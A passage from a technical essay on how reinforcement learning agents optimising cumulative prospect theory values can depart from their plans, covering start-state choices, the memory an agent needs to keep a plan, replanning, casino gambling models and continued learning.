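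Larger systems can use the same kind of objective. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) introduced a two-step method for training deep neural networks on the CPT value of full-episode rewards and applied it to a simulated robot moving through a crowd. With suitable settings, bad outcomes were less frequent than under training on the average reward, while the best outcomes were only slightly worse. This supports using the objective to manage risk, but it does not show whether the robot would have chosen differently if it had re-evaluated halfway across the crowd. Testing that would require a second valuation from the robot's position at that moment.

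### Which start is the policy committed to?

So far, every episode has started at the root. A designer may instead start episodes in many different states, perhaps to give the agent practice in situations it would otherwise seldom reach. There are then at least two ways to define the objective.

Lepel and Barakat draw a random start state for each episode and pool all the returns into one distribution before computing the CPT value. In one of their grid tasks, episodes begin on a random square in the top three rows, so the distribution mixes returns from near and distant squares. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, work with a related family of risk measures and instead compute a separate value for each start state, then average these values. The two approaches agree for the mean return, but they can lead to different policies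 for a CPT value.

In a version of the small problem without the sure 950, an agent at the root always enters. If a share s of the training episodes begin directly at B, an episode reaches B with probability q = 0.25 + 0.75s. At B, the policy gets no information about how the episode got there and must always play the same action.

With pooled returns, Safe is worth 3,000 × w(q) and Risky is worth 4,000 × w(0.8q). With separate values, Safe is worth 872 from the root and 3,000 from B, while Risky is worth 1,043 from the root and 2,430 from B. The average of each option's two values depends on s.

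| Share of episodes starting at B | Pooled: Safe | Pooled: Risky | Averaged: Safe | Averaged: Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 872 | 1,043 | 872 | 1,043 |
| 25% | 1,167 | 1,378 | 1,404 | 1,390 |
| 50% | 1,464 | 1,683 | 1,936 | 1,736 |
| 90% | 2,244 | 2,244 | 2,787 | 2,291 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 2,430 | 3,000 | 2,430 |

Risky is the better choice until about 90% of episodes start at B under the pooled objective, but only until about 23% do under the averaged objective. If half of the episodes start at B, training therefore produces Risky under the pooled objective and Safe under the averaged one, even with the same u, w, x₀ and environment.

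This happens because pooling treats the choice of start state as one more gamble. Safe is attractive at B because it makes 3,000 certain. But if half of the episodes start at the root, an agent that always plays Safe wins 3,000 in only 62.5% of all episodes. Neither option gives a certain win in the pooled distribution, and Risky's larger prize outweighs its lower chance of winning. The averaged objective evaluates the episodes that start at B separately, so it still counts Safe's 3,000 as certain there. Safe's advantage from B is 570, while Risky's advantage from the root is only 171, so a fairly small share of starts at B is enough to make the averaged objective favor Safe.

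(The calculation allows only deterministic choices at B. If the policy can mix, the pooled objective changes over more gradually. At a share of 90%, playing Risky one time in ten is worth about 2,322, more than either pure choice.)

A policy trained on pooled returns is therefore precommitted to the plan that looked best before the episode's start was known. If half the training episodes started at B and the deployed agent also starts there, it will play Risky, although Safe has the highest CPT value from B. The agent is still following its original plan and hasn't changed its mind along the way. The averaged objective values each start separately, but the policy must still use the same action at B whether the episode started there or at the root. If it could tell the two cases apart, it could play Risky after starting at the root and Safe after starting at B.

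The right definition depends on whose risk is being measured. In the traffic test, Prashanth and colleagues computed a CPT value for each route through the road network and averaged these values, weighted by how many drivers used each route. Routes are not formally start states, but the same reasoning applies. A driver compares today's delay with other delays on the same route and does not regard having that route as luck. A company that runs a large fleet and cares about its overall results might reasonably pool the delays from all routes. A designer who adds starts at B only to speed up learning probably intends neither definition, and can instead compute the CPT value from the episodes that start where the deployed agent will.

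### Prospect theory in language-model training

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, the best-known use of prospect theory in training language models, leaves out the part of the theory that causes the conflict at B. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which trains a model on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. The usual alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, needs pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other.

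KTO assigns each response an implied reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of producing it and a fixed reference model's. It compares this reward with a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. A value function then turns the difference into a gain or loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the usual power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable, with a logistic curve, and gave desirable and undesirable responses separate weights in place of λ. In their tests, KTO matched or exceeded Direct Preference Optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

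KTO omits probability weighting on the grounds that people do not see the full distribution of what a language model might produce. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, defines its loss as a plain average over prompts and responses, with no function w to distort the probabilities of different values.

This removes the source of inconsistency in the small problem. Averaging the values of complete responses is a form of expected utility, which is time-consistent as long as the reference point stays fixed. KTO also scores a single response to a prompt, not the total reward of a long task with chance events. So although KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, its name is no reason to expect a model trained with it to make plans and then drop them.

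In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) bring probability distortion back into this line of work. They argue that clipping, a common way to keep training updates small, reproduces a bias in how people perceive probabilities, and they build such distortions into several training methods, including KTO. With data collected in advance, the modified methods performed as well as methods that keep sampling from the current model, and ran up to six times faster. But they distort the probabilities of a model's possible outputs, while the argument about B concerns the probabilities of total returns, so that argument does not apply to these methods without further assumptions.

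## What must the agent remember to keep to its plan?

A frozen policy keeps to its plan because nothing re-evaluates it. But it can only follow a plan it can express, and expressing the plan may require a memory of the rewards the agent has already collected. Memory can also help an agent that re-evaluates its options halfway, because with the right memory it reaches the same answer as it did at the start.

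For a CPT value, the agent needs only a running total of the rewards so far to express the best plan. That total is generally not enough to make a later re-evaluation agree with the plan.

### Expressing the best plan

Lepel and Barakat use a two-step example to prove that an optimal policy may need to observe more than the state and the time step. The first step pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0. The utility of a return x is 1 − exp(−x/2), and the weighting function is the one from their single-decision example, which gives the best tenth of outcomes half of the weight.

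Let p₀ be the probability that the agent gambles after a first reward of 0, and p₁ the probability that it gambles after a first reward of 1. The CPT value is then approximately

0.393·w(1 − p₀/4) + 0.239·w(1/2 + (p₀ − p₁)/4) + 0.145·w(p₁/4)

The coefficients are the utility gained by going from a return of 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3. Each is multiplied by the weighted probability of reaching at least the higher return.

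The agent can reach a return of 3 only by gambling after a first reward of 1. Under the best plan, it gambles in 40% of those cases, so that exactly a tenth of all episodes end with 3, and it never gambles after a first reward of 0. This plan has a value of 0.625. If the policy cannot depend on the first reward, the agent has to gamble equally often after a 0 and after a 1. The best rate is still 40%, but when the agent gambles after a 0, winning brings the return only to 2 and losing leaves it at 0. This lowers the value to 0.616.

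The gap is small, but it appears even with an exponential utility. Without probability weighting, an agent with this utility doesn't need to remember its rewards. Since exp(−(z + x)/2) = exp(−z/2)·exp(−x/2), a reward z already collected scales the utility of every option by the same factor and cannot change their ranking. With probability weighting, the agent needs to know its total reward so far to keep to its plan.

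An agent can optimise few utilities exactly without remembering its total reward so far. Dynamic programming works back from the end of the task one state at a time. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that without extra memory, this method can exactly optimise only linear and exponential utilities, even if it tracks the full distribution of returns. Prospect theory's utility is neither, because it has a kink at the reference point.

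A policy that observes only the state, the time step and the accumulated reward can do as well as any policy that uses more of the past. To prove this, Lepel and Barakat start with an arbitrary policy, which may use any details of the past. They calculate how often it chooses each action across all the histories that bring it to state s at step t with accumulated reward z. They then construct a new policy that chooses actions with those frequencies whenever it is in s at step t with accumulated reward z.

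Both policies begin with the same distribution over states and totals. If the distributions match at step t, they also match at step t + 1, because the next state and total depend only on the current state, total and action. So they match at the end, where the total is the return. The CPT value depends only on the distribution of the return, so the new policy has the same CPT value as the old one.

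The new policy may have to randomise where the old one did not. If the old policy plays Safe after one history and Risky after another with the same total, the new policy mixes the two actions. The theorem also assumes that the state and action determine the reward. A designer can satisfy this assumption by replacing a random reward with a random move to one of several intermediate states.

Lepel and Barakat also compared the two types of policy in training. In their task, the first step pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1, an even chance of 3 or 0, and a sure 0. Over 20 runs, the policy that observed its total did better when the utility was neither linear nor exponential. It had no advantage with an exponential utility. The experiment varies the utility and not the weighting function, so it illustrates the older result about expected utility.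 The case for memory under weighting depends on the calculation above.

Under Tversky and Kahneman's median utility, with a reference point of 0 and undistorted probabilities, the best choice in this task depends on the total reward so far. After a first reward of −1, the sure 1 brings the return to 0, which is worth 0. The gamble leads to a return of 2 or −1 and is worth 0.5 × 1.84 − 0.5 × 2.25 ≈ −0.20, so the agent should take the sure 1. After a first reward of 1, the sure 1 is worth 1.84 and the gamble about 2.19, so the agent should gamble.

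### Where the running total comes from

The device comes from work on conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. At level α, CVaR is the average of the worst share α of outcomes, so at level 0.1 it is the average of the worst tenth. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how to maximise the CVaR of a whole episode's return by adding one number to the state. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, summarise the method in an equation:

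max_π CVaR_α(Z) = max_b { b + (1/α) · max_π E[min(Z − b, 0)] }

Here Z is the return under the policy π, and b is a threshold. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is an expected-utility problem, so the agent needs to remember only how much of b it still has to earn. The designer solves this problem for different thresholds and keeps the best one. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the same method for an agent that must infer rewards from human comparisons, some of which are falsified. The agent starts with a threshold and subtracts each estimated reward from it.

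Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call the carried number "stock" in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) and apply it to many other goals. They note that David Kreps outlined something similar in 1977. One of their examples is an agent that should collect exactly three apples. Its stock starts at −3, each apple adds 1, and its utility falls as the final stock gets further from zero. If the stock starts at −2, the same policy collects two apples. They also built a deep-learning agent that observes its stock, and a single trained copy could achieve a range of specified scores in the video game Pong.

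### Agreeing with the plan later

An agent that maximizes expected utility can keep to its plan by remembering its running total. In the task where the first step pays 1 or −1, suppose the agent has just lost 1 and its plan is to take the sure 1. If it ignores the loss when it re-evaluates, the sure 1 is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2.63 ≈ 1.31, so it gambles and breaks the plan. If it counts the loss, it repeats the calculation behind the plan and takes the sure 1.

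A construction by Ávila Pires and colleagues shows why this works in general. It replaces the reward at each step with the change in the utility of the running total. Over an undiscounted episode, these changes add up to the utility of the return, apart from a constant. The task is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the running total as part of the state, so it has a Bellman equation, and the best plan from the start remains best at every later point it reaches. Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that no such rewards exist for an objective that is not an expected utility.

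Under probability weighting, the agreement no longer holds. In the small problem, the agent always arrives at B at the same time step and with a total of 0, so observing the time step and total gives it no new information. Its policy could already specify Risky at B, but if the agent re-evaluates there, it still switches to Safe.

Ávila Pires and colleagues call the property that fails here indifference to mixtures. Under this property, a plan that is at least as good as another from every situation the agent might be in, judged one situation at a time, is also at least as good when chance picks the situation. Formally, let K(G) be the value of a distribution of returns G, and let G(s, c) and G′(s, c) be the returns of two plans from state s with running total c. If K(G(s, c)) ≥ K(G′(s, c)) for all s and c, then K(G(S, C)) ≥ K(G′(S, C)) for every random pair (S, C).

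Expected utility always has this property. Its value for a lottery over situations is the average of its values in the separate situations, and averaging cannot reverse an inequality that holds in all of them. The CPT value does not have it, as the small problem shows:

| Choice at B | Value at B | Value if the agent misses B | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3,000 | 0 | 872 |
| Risky | 2,430 | 0 | 1,043 |

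Safe is at least as good in both situations, yet Risky is better when a draw decides between them.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that for any objective without this property, greedy dynamic programming fails on some task, even if it starts with the best achievable distribution of returns for every state. A greedy policy chooses the action that looks best assuming the next state will yield its own best distribution. At B, that distribution is a sure 3,000, so the greedy policy takes the sure 950 at the root, as the sophisticated agent does, and misses the plan worth 1,043.

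The proof relies on monotonicity, which means that improving what follows a step must never make the whole worse. The example violates this, because replacing Risky with Safe raises the value at B by 570 but lowers the value at the root by 171. Methods that learn values state by state also rely on monotonicity.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, indifference to mixtures is both necessary and sufficient for dynamic programming to work. This requirement is slightly weaker than expected utility. For example, an objective that depends only on whether the return is certain not to be negative meets the requirement but is not an expected utility. It meets the requirement because a lottery over situations is certain to avoid a loss exactly when every situation it can produce is certain to avoid one.

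### Remembering what did not happen

Mark Machina, the economist who proposed that unreached branches should still count, argued in 1989 that the mistake lies in how the agent re-evaluates. At B, it applies the CPT formula to the remaining options as if the gamble that led there had never existed. Suppose it also remembers that it had a 25% chance of reaching B and would otherwise have received nothing. It then compares

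4,000·w(0.2) ≈ 1,043 with 3,000·w(0.25) ≈ 872

and keeps to Risky.

The same method works for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the return. Suppose the plan leads to some point with probability p, and let F be the distribution of returns in all other cases. At that point, the agent values each continuation as part of the whole lottery, which gives the continuation with probability p and F with probability 1 − p. If the original plan was the best, no continuation can score higher than the planned one, because putting it into the original plan would have produced a better plan at the start.

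The agent must remember both p and what the missed branch would have paid, because if missing B pays 5,000, the best plan from the root is Safe. In longer tasks, that payment depends on what the agent would have done on the missed branch, so it must also remember its plan for situations that can no longer arise.

This kind of memory also lets an agent follow the result of a random draw, as the best plan for the small problem requires. If the draw selects the 950, an agent that remembers the draw takes it, because entering after this result too would mean always entering, which is worth 1,043, while following the draw is worth 1,048.

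Machina's best-known illustration has the same structure. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After one child wins the toss, the other points out that the mother still prefers a coin toss to handing over the treat without one, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because the losing child has already had a fair chance.

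Many decision theorists object that outcomes which can no longer happen should not affect the agent's choice. Two agents at B with the same options, utility and weighting function could choose differently, one Safe and the other Risky, because of payments that neither can still receive. It is also unclear how far back the agent should remember. Agents whose memories start at different points in the past can disagree about what to do now, much as the choice of start states changed the trained action at B.

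Machina replies that this objection assumes what is in dispute. An agent can safely ignore missed branches if the value of one branch does not depend on the others, as with expected utility. With probability weighting, a branch's value does depend on the others, because the weight on the 4,000 came from its place in the whole lottery. Machina compares risk to consumption. Someone who has eaten dinner does not choose the next meal as if they hadn't eaten, and an agent that has borne a 75% risk of getting nothing need not choose as if it had never faced that risk.

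This shows that counting missed branches is coherent, but not that every prospect-theory agent should do it. The sophisticated agent is also coherent, since it foresees that it will ignore those branches at B and therefore takes the 950. When someone builds an agent, it matters whose risk the CPT value measures. If a company runs thousands of episodes and cares about the spread of their returns, the branches missed in one episode occur in others, so the company has good reason to want Risky at B. A person who goes through a single episode may see no reason to base the choice on a payment they missed. The people in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment who survived the opening draw gave no sign of counting the losing branch.

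### When one number is enough

A full record of missed branches can be very large, but with CVaR the agent can keep to its plan by remembering one number. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows this with a two-stage problem in which the agent maximises CVaR at level 0.1. In state A, going left gives a certain reward of −4, while going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B (not the earlier state B). In state B, going right gives a reward of 0, while going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

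If the agent goes right at A, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the episodes that reach B. Their average is 0 if it goes right at B, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it goes left. The best plan is therefore to go right at A and left at B. But at B, the agent considers the worst tenth of the outcomes still ahead. If it goes left, that tenth is a loss of 2, so it abandons the plan and goes right.

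The agent can keep to its plan by updating the level. At any later point, the new level is the chance that the episode will end up in the original worst tenth, given where the agent is now. At B that is certain, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1.0. CVaR at level 1.0 is the ordinary mean, so the agent compares 0.7 with 0 and goes left as planned. On the branch that pays 2, the level drops to 0. Weighted by probability, the levels on the two branches average to the original one, since 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

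Bäuerle and Ott's threshold, b, has the same effect. For this plan, b = 1 is an optimal threshold. At B, going left has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and going right has a shortfall of 1, so the agent again goes left. An agent minimising CVaR is not indifferent to mixtures, but once b is fixed it is minimising an expected shortfall, and so it is indifferent to them.

Gagne and Dayan also compared a fixed and an updated level in a gridworld. The agent starts at the top left. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. It can slip downwards on any move, and slips twice as often when moving right. With the level fixed at 0.18, the agent sets out to the right but turns back once it has slipped down a row. With an updated level, it keeps heading right in every row, including the bottom one. A new agent that started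 in the bottom row with a level of 0.18 would go left from the same squares.

Moghimi and Ku report a result by Hau and colleagues (2023) that updating the level can explain an optimal policy but cannot reliably find one. Gagne and Dayan computed their gridworld policies with a method to which this result applies, so those policies may not be exactly optimal. Their two-stage problem has only three plans, so the arithmetic above is enough to confirm which is best.

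An agent that optimizes a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels, must remember more than one number. Moghimi and Ku show that it has to update every level and its weight. The update to a level's weight depends on the current chance of ending up among the bad outcomes that level covers, divided by the chance at the start. The weight grows if this ratio is above the weighted average for all the levels, and shrinks if it is below. This still does not cover ordinary prospect theory, because spectral measures never give better outcomes more weight than worse ones, whereas the usual weighting function also inflates the chance of the very best outcomes.

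Under prospect theory, an agent can keep to its plan without remembering every missed branch. Training credits each return using Lepel and Barakat's function φ, which measures how much a little extra probability of that return would add to the CPT value at the start. Suppose the designer computes φ for the best plan, freezes it, and has the agent maximise the average φ of its final return. If w is smooth, no other policy can achieve a higher average than the plan. If one could, shifting a little probability towards it would have raised the CPT value at the start, so the plan would not have been the best. Because φ is now a fixed function of the return, this is an expected-utility problem, and the agent only needs to remember its running total.

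In the small problem without the sure 950, the slope of w at 0.2 is about 0.63, so the frozen φ assigns a value of 1,895 to 3,000 and 2,527 to 4,000. At B, Safe scores 1,895 and Risky scores 0.8 × 2,527 ≈ 2,022, so the agent keeps to Risky. However, φ is specific to one plan in one environment. If the odds at B differ from those used in planning, an agent with the full record can work out the best response, but an agent with only the frozen φ may choose wrongly.

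The table assumes that the policy always observes the state and the time step, that the reference point stays fixed, and that the agent breaks ties in favour of its plan.

| What else the agent carries | Objective | Does replanning keep to the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average return or exponential utility | Yes |
| Nothing | CPT value | Not in general; the policy may be unable to express the plan |
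| Accumulated reward | Any expected utility | Yes |
| Accumulated reward | CPT value with probability weighting | Not in general; it fails at B in the small problem |
| Accumulated reward, the probability of getting here and the returns on missed branches | CPT value with probability weighting | Yes |
| Accumulated reward and a frozen φ | CPT value with smooth probability weighting | Yes, while the environment matches the one used in planning |
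| Remaining threshold | CVaR | Yes |
| Updated tail level | CVaR | Yes, once the best plan is known |
| Several updated tail levels and their weights | Spectral risk measure | Yes, once the best plan is known |

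## What happens when the agent replans or learns from where it stands?

A system that acts in the physical world often replans at every step, which is called receding-horizon control or model predictive control. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a repeating cycle of estimating the current state, planning from it, applying only the first action and taking new measurements. Replanning corrects errors because, if a robot slips or its model of the world is slightly wrong, the next plan starts from where the robot actually is.

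If the agent has a prospect-theory objective and lacks the memory that would make replanning harmless, the same cycle can change what it does even when its model is perfect and nothing has gone wrong.

### The replanning loop

Suppose the agent is in state s and has already collected a reward of z. It then goes through these steps:

1. It treats s as the start of a new episode, with z already counted towards the return.
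2. It finds the policy for the remaining steps that gives the highest CPT value of z plus the rewards still to come, using the probabilities as they stand at s.
3. It executes the first action of that policy.
4. It observes the next state and goes back to step 1.

In the small problem, the loop produces the plan "enter, then Risky" at the root. If the agent reaches B, the loop runs again and produces Safe.

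This is the naive agent of the economic literature. In *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) compute a naive gambler's strategy by solving the whole problem again at every point. Each solution is a precommitted plan, but the gambler follows it for only one period before replanning.

Replanning doesn't always lead to naive behaviour. Without probability weighting, it leaves the agent's plan unchanged. If the agent keeps a record of the missed branch, it sticks with Risky at B. If it correctly predicts that it will replan at B and choose Safe, it takes the sure 950, as the sophisticated agent does.

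That prediction has to be accurate. Planners often predict the agent's later choices by using a stored policy to simulate the steps beyond their search. But if the stored policy is the precommitted one, the planner at the root predicts Risky and enters, then rejects Risky when it replans at B.

How often the agent replans also matters. *AdaReP* (2026) compares controllers that replan at every step, after a fixed number of actions, or when the state differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. Between replans, the agent follows its plan. In the small problem, an agent that replans only after every second action never reconsiders at B and acts like the precommitted agent.

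A planning horizon that moves with the agent can make its behaviour depart from its plan without any attitude to risk, so such a gap is not in itself evidence of probability weighting. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that planned five blocks of actions ahead and scored only the predicted distance to the goal at the end of the fifth. When the goal was one block away, a plan that arrived at once and a plan that arrived later got the same score. Each replan started a new count of five blocks, so the controller kept postponing its arrival. It settled too far from the goal to count as success, and giving it four times as many steps didn't help. Changing the score to favour prompt arrival fixed the problem.

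### Plan and behaviour in Barberis's casino

Barberis's casino model shows how far a naive agent can depart from its plan. The gambler can make up to five fair bets of equal size and leave after any of them. The reference point stays at the wealth the gambler arrived with. One of the main examples uses α = 0.95, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, so the gambler distorts probabilities more than the median student did but minds losses less.

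The best plan at the start is to leave after losing the first bet, or on falling back to zero later, and otherwise to play all five rounds. The naive gambler enters with this plan. In fact, it leaves if it is ahead after three rounds, and keeps betting to the end if it is behind. For bets of 1, and with no randomising, the two ways of playing compare as follows:

| Final result | Chance under the plan | Chance under actual behaviour |
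|---|---|---|
| +5 | 3% | 0% |
| +3 | 9% | 12.5% |
| +1 | 6% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 31% | 19% |
| −1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| −3 | 0% | 16% |
| −5 | 0% | 3% |
| CPT value at the start | 0.34 | −0.71 |
| Average number of bets | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Not playing has a value of 0, so the gambler enters because its plan is worth 0.34, but it ends up with a prospect worse than not playing. Since the bets are fair, it loses no money on average. In a real casino, the average loss grows with the number of bets, and Barberis finds that the naive gambler stays longer than the precommitted one for most, but not all, parameter values.

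The plan rules out large losses because five losses in a row, like five wins, have a weight of 0.13 at the start, about four times their true probability. After four losses, a fifth has a weight of 0.35, below its probability of 0.5.

A short calculation shows why the naive gambler never stops while it is behind. Suppose it is x down with one round left, and let u be the utility of losses without the factor λ, which cancels. Leaving costs u(x). Betting costs

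u(x − 1) + w(½)·[u(x + 1) − u(x − 1)].

Each further unit of loss counts for no more than the one before it, so the term in square brackets is at most 2·[u(x) − u(x − 1)]. With the standard weighting function, w(½) is below ½, so betting is always better than leaving. With more rounds left, the gambler could still plan to bet once and then leave, so continuing is still better. Hu and colleagues prove this for gamblers who may also randomise.

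By the same inequality, a gambler who is x ahead with one round left does better to leave than to play. With several rounds left, the gambler may still play, because it can plan for an unlikely large win. In the example, it plays on after winning the first bet and again after winning the second.

To see how common the reversal is, Barberis tried 20 values each of α from 0 to 1, γ from 0.3 to 1 and λ from 1 to 4. The naive gambler enters for 1,813 of these combinations. In 1,021 of them (56%), it plans to limit its losses but roughly reverses the plan once it is playing. In the other 792, it plans to leave early with gains and stay longer with losses, and it mostly does so. The 56% is a share of parameter combinations, not of people, but the other 792 combinations mostly lie far from the standard estimates.

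All this depends on keeping the reference point at the gambler's initial wealth. If the planner reset it to current wealth at every replan, the gambler in the example would play three rounds and then leave, whether it was winning or losing. Only two rounds would remain, and no plan of two bets has a positive value when gains and losses are measured from current wealth (again without randomising).

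### Longer games and games without an end

Barberis found the best plan by trying all of them, which soon takes too long as rounds are added. On Hu and colleagues' desktop computer, this took 27 hours for seven rounds and would have taken an estimated 300 days for eight. Their own method first finds the best distribution of final winnings the gambler can achieve, then finds a rule for when to leave that produces it. It solves a 50-round game in about seven hours. They published the work as *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2023).

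With ten rounds and λ = 1.5, the gap between plan and behaviour depends on the strength of the weighting:

| α | γ | Plan at the start | Naive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | Limit losses, mostly play on when ahead | Roughly the reverse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Limit losses, sometimes stop when ahead | Roughly the reverse |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Stop when ahead, play on when behind | The same except at two points |
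| 0.95 | 0.95 | Stay out | Stay out |

Probability weighting is very weak in the third row, so replanning does almost no harm. The gambler still keeps playing while behind, but in this case it had planned to.

*Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) removes the deadline. In its numerical example, the precommitted gambler leaves as soon as it is 1 down, which happens 89% of the time. The naive gambler enters with the same plan, but once it is 1 down, it plans to leave at 2 down. At 2 down it plans to leave at 3 down, and this continues to at least 5 down, where it plans to leave at 6 down. Each plan is cautious on its own, and anyone who inspected only the current one would expect the gambler to leave if it lost the next bet.

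The example uses a simpler weighting function, w(p) = p^0.52, that allows an exact solution. This function overweights every probability, including the larger ones that the usual function underweights.

With the median parameter estimates for people, the game without a deadline has no best plan. A gain of size x with probability 1/x has a mean of 1 however large x is, but its CPT value grows without limit, roughly as x^(0.88 − 0.61). The gambler can therefore always improve a plan by aiming for a larger, less likely win. Step 2 of the replanning loop then has no solution, and He and colleagues show that some way of playing on is always more attractive to the gambler than leaving. A designer who wants a working replanner with these parameters has to limit the length of the task or the size of the return.

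### Search at run time under risk objectives

No published experiment seems to have run this loop in a learned or robotic system with a cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value computed on the whole return. The evidence about naive prospect-theory replanners comes from exact calculations in models like the casino. *Planning under non-rational perception of uncertain spatial costs* (2019) is the closest engineering work. It applies CPT to the uncertain cost of each place on a map, then searches for a good path across the map. Because it applies CPT to each place rather than to the total return, it doesn't test whether an agent would abandon its plan on the way.

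Several planners exist for other risk measures, and they generally avoid the conflict by design. Some use a time-consistent objective. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Their planner applies CVaR at every step to the value of the next step, and they distinguish this nested target from the CVaR of the whole return. In their tests, it reduced catastrophic outcomes when the safest action differed from the one with the best average. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2015) also uses a time-consistent objective, for receding-horizon control.

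Other planners carry information forward. The search in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scores cumulative returns, including rewards received before the search began. In *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025), the policy depends on the remaining risk budget.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) shows how easily a replanner could lose such information. Its risk measure corresponds to exponential utility and its rewards are discounted, so the search reduces its sensitivity to risk with every step into the future. If a system started a new search at each state and reset the sensitivity to its original level, it would be more averse to risk at later steps than its first plan specified. To stay consistent with that plan, it has to carry over the reduced level.

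### Two kinds of continued learning

An agent may also go on learning after deployment. Whether this changes its type depends on which start the updates use.

In the first kind, the program keeps collecting complete episodes from the original start and adjusts the whole policy to raise the CPT value at that start. This continues the training that produced the precommitted agent. If the payments change, the agent may adopt a different plan for the next episode, but it still chooses that plan by its value at the original start. At B, the update still favours Risky.

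The second kind treats every state the agent reaches as a new start. For each available action, the program estimates the CPT value of the return from that state onwards, with the rest of the policy as it is. It then changes only the action at that state. If the agent from the small problem begins with the precommitted plan, it goes through three phases:

| Phase | Action at the root | Action at B | Value from the root |
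|---|---|---|---|
| Before further learning | Enter | Risky | 1,043 |
| After the update at B | Enter | Safe | 872 |
| After the next update at the root | Take 950 | Safe | 950 |

Safe has the higher value from B, so the agent switches to it. For a while it still enters, behaving exactly like the naive agent. Once the estimates at the root reflect its new choice at B, the agent takes the 950, as the sophisticated agent does. It has learned the consequences of its own later choices without ever explicitly forecasting them.

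The naive phase can last a long time if the agent learns from stored episodes. Suppose it estimates the value of entering from a mixture of old visits to B, where it played Risky, and new ones, where it played Safe. The estimate stays above 950 until the old visits make up less than about 12% of the mixture, so until then the agent keeps entering even though it now plays Safe at B.

The sequence in the table assumes that the program compares the full value of each action. A policy gradient changes probabilities in small steps and can get stuck. If the policy plays Risky at B every time, its value from B is 2,430. Playing Safe one time in ten lowers this to about 2,422, because winning is still far from certain and the agent gives up some chances of 4,000. The value starts to rise only when the policy plays Safe more often than that. So a policy that has settled firmly on Risky may stay there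 even when every update starts from B.

The root has a weaker trap. Once B has switched to Safe, a gradient method that starts from always entering can stall when it enters about 55% of the time, at a value of about 890. The barrier is so low that the noise in ordinary training might carry the policy over it, but the policy isn't guaranteed to reach the sure 950.

The outcome also changes if the updates from each start adjust all later actions. Updates from the root then push the choice at B towards Risky, while updates from B push it towards Safe. An agent that always enters reaches B in a quarter of its episodes, so B makes up one in five starts. Averaging the separate values favours Safe only when that share is above about 23%, so here it narrowly favours Risky. Treating every state as a new start therefore leads to Safe at B only if the value from B alone controls the action there, or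 has enough weight in the average.

### An agent that observes its own behaviour

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study a procedure much like the second kind of learning. Their gambler repeats the same game, sees what it actually did, and takes that into account the next time. The game has at most T rounds, and the gambler may randomise. Their procedure is the following:

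1. At every decision point, find the best complete plan from there and record its first action. Together, these actions form the naive strategy.
2. At every decision point, choose the best present action on the assumption that all later actions will follow the recorded strategy.
3. Record the new actions as the strategy, and repeat step 2 until it matches the sophisticated strategy.

Hu and Zhou compute the sophisticated strategy separately by working back from the end of the game. They prove that the procedure reaches the same strategy after at most T − 1 repetitions. The naive and sophisticated gamblers already make the same choice in the last round before the deadline, because neither has a later choice to predict. After one repetition, the gambler also makes the sophisticated choice one round earlier, because it now correctly predicts the final choice. Each further repetition extends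 the agreement by at least one round towards the start.

The small problem has two decisions, so one repetition is enough. The naive strategy is to enter and then play Safe. Once the agent expects this, it takes the 950. Huang and colleagues' earlier procedure works the same way in continuous time, and Hu and Zhou add the limit on how many repetitions it can take.

In a five-round casino with α = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the naive gambler enters, mostly leaves when it is ahead, and plays on when it is behind. After one repetition it stays out, and after two its strategy matches the sophisticated one at every point. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the naive gambler stays out at first and reaches the sophisticated strategy after one repetition. Learning about its own behaviour makes it slightly more willing to play, so it enters with a small probability.

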